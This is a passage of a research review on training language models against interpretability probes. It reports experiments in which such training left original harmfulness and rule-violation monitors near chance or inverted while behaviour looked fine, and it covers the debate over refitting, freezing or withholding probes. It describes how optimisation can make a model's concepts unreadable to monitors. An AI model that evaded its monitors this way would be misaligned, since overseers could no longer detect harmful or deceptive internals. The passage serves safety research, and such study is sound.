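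| Number puzzles, score as reward only | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the score | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

All of the puzzle models almost entirely stopped opening the forbidden file, so nobody could tell from their behaviour that one group's original monitor was performing close to chance.

For harmful answers, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when Fel and colleagues used it as a reward. To isolate the effect of the gradient, they started with a loss that a frozen copy computed from the model's text, then added a penalty that passed gradients through the original probe. The penalty lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in the Mistral chatbot and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the Llama one.

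Using the original probes at a different layer would not have helped much. The penalty was applied at layer 19, but its gradient also passed through the earlier layers, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. After 400 updates, Mistral's original probe at layer 19 had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning that when it compared a harmful answer with a safe one, it rated the harmful one as safer about 70% of the time. Refitted linear probes still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

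A probe can still work as a monitor after the model's direction for a concept moves. When the reward came from a frozen copy, Mistral's difference-of-means direction for harm turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still scored 0.84. The probe works as long as harmful and safe answers stay separated along its own direction, even if their averages shift in other directions.

These chatbots showed little sign of the nonlinear code from the toy network. A nonlinear probe beat a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as in models trained without a harm penalty. One plausible reason is that the toy network could recover its accuracy only by encoding the concept again, whereas nothing in the chatbots' loss rewarded harmful answers (β in the derivation was close to zero).

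Fel and colleagues tested the refitted probes by having each trained model process puzzle attempts by the original model and answers from an existing dataset. A high score shows that the trained model still represents a violation when it processes one. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch a new kind of violation in the trained model's own output.

### Frozen and refitted probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues had to keep refitting the probe to make answers much less harmful. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that when the probe stayed frozen, the harmful feature was still linearly encoded, but on the other side of the probe's boundary.

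Suppose a probe gives harmful answers a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, and the penalty is max(0, 1 + score). Shifting every activation so that all scores fall by 3 puts harmful answers at −1 and harmless ones at −5. The penalty is now zero for both, although the answers need not have changed. A monitor with its threshold at 0 flags nothing, but the AUROC is still 1.0 because harmful answers still score higher than harmless ones. Refitting the probe on labelled examples moves the boundary to −3, halfway between the groups. Harmful answers then score 2 again, so a uniform shift no longer lowers the penalty for long, and it becomes easier to lower the penalty by changing the text.

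Libon and colleagues found that new linear probes, fitted after training, detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes fitted to the original model. They present this as evidence against a blanket ban on training with such tools. It is evidence at level 2. Fel and colleagues found that the original harmfulness probe deteriorated about equally whether the training probe was frozen or refitted. Refitting therefore improves the training signal but does not protect a monitor already in use.

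Ordinary training can damage probes as well. In Wehner and Fritz's DPO runs, held-out probes, which were not used in training, scored 0.866 when a text classifier chose the preference pairs, 0.938 when one probe chose them, and 0.994 when ten probes did. Refitted probes scored 0.770, 0.926 and 0.992, respectively. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score favours keeping the features that the probe uses. The results come from one noisy run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

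Some training leaves concepts linearly readable. The probes in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* scored at least 0.998 on the aligned models, and harmfulness stayed linearly readable after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning did not use a probe, so these models are a useful comparison for the damage that appears when training does use one.

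The evidence on probes is thin. The harmfulness comparisons used one seed per setting, and most lasted only 50 updates. The puzzle experiments used three seeds per method, but only one 9-billion-parameter model. Longer training can also damage the original probe when a frozen copy supplies the reward, as it did in Mistral's final layers. Fel and colleagues say it remains open whether their mostly favourable results would hold for the largest models and training runs.

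### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Some researchers think that developers should never train on interpretability tools. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025, and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the tools they use to analyse that method.

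Suppose a probe fires on 95% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If nobody has trained against the probe, a model on which it doesn't fire is probably honest, provided deceptive models aren't much more common than honest ones. If training has penalised every activation that makes the probe fire, it won't fire on a model that became honest or on one that now represents deception in a way the probe doesn't detect, so the developer can no longer use it to tell them apart. Checks on outputs are easier to replace, because a developer who trains on outputs can still inspect the model's internals. Once training has also acted on the internals, there may be no deeper level to inspect.

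People who favour research on these methods mostly accept the mechanism. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that future alignment methods will probably use interpretability in training, and that gradient descent can rotate a representation far more easily than it can change a large circuit. This agrees with the derivation, in which the linear return begins at the first step. Supporters disagree with critics about how general the failure is. All training optimises some stand-in for what people want, and supporters see no reason to assume that internal stand-ins always fail worse than external ones. Existing lie detectors are also too unreliable to serve as a final test, so a ban on these methods would protect a test that developers don't yet have.

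Fel and colleagues argue that re-encoding follows predictable patterns, and that if developers can list and detect its forms, they can study and perhaps control it. The argument's weakness is that the list may be incomplete, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. Research on models trained to evade monitors also shows that optimisation can defeat many kinds of probe.

Byrnes accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. But in Byrnes's view, the failure depends on the interpretability tool's output changing the same representation that the tool reads. Byrnes proposes a system with separate parts for beliefs and desires. The tool would read the beliefs, and the resulting reward would update only the desires, so no gradient would directly push beliefs into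 a form the tool can't read.

About a week after publishing his post, Byrnes added a correction: if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that does not trigger the tool, the reward can still make that plan more common. The same limit applies when a developer blocks the gradient through a probe's score or computes the score with a frozen copy. Both methods remove the direct pressure to move the concept, which is consistent with the original probes surviving better in those runs, but training still reinforces any text that the probe wrongly scores as safe. Language models also have no obvious division between beliefs and desires. One commenter on the post suggested creating one with gradient routing, but noted that a suitable set of weights may not exist.

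Another reply is to keep some tools out of training. A commenter on *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that training on one probe makes that probe unreliable but leaves uncorrelated probes usable, especially stronger ones. Goodfire makes a similar proposal, reasoning that tools used in training must be fast because they run on every example, whereas a final audit happens once and can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. Goodfire also concedes that if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, they may fail together. Probes at neighbouring layers did fail together in the harmfulness runs, so the tools kept out of training need to differ from those used in it by more than the layer they read.

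Critics and supporters disagree most about refitting the probes. Critics consider it the riskiest choice, because a penalty that tracks a concept as its representation changes rewards the network for making the concept unreadable to that whole family of probes. This happened in the toy network with frequent updates. Libon and colleagues' penalty, however, changed behaviour only with refitting, and new linear probes could still read their models. Both sides can cite experiments, but neither has one from a long training run in which the task strongly rewards the penalised concept. Critics also fear that developers will adopt any method that improves their models unless someone has first shown that it breaks their monitors. Supporters see this as a reason to run those experiments now, on models small enough that a broken monitor would do little harm.
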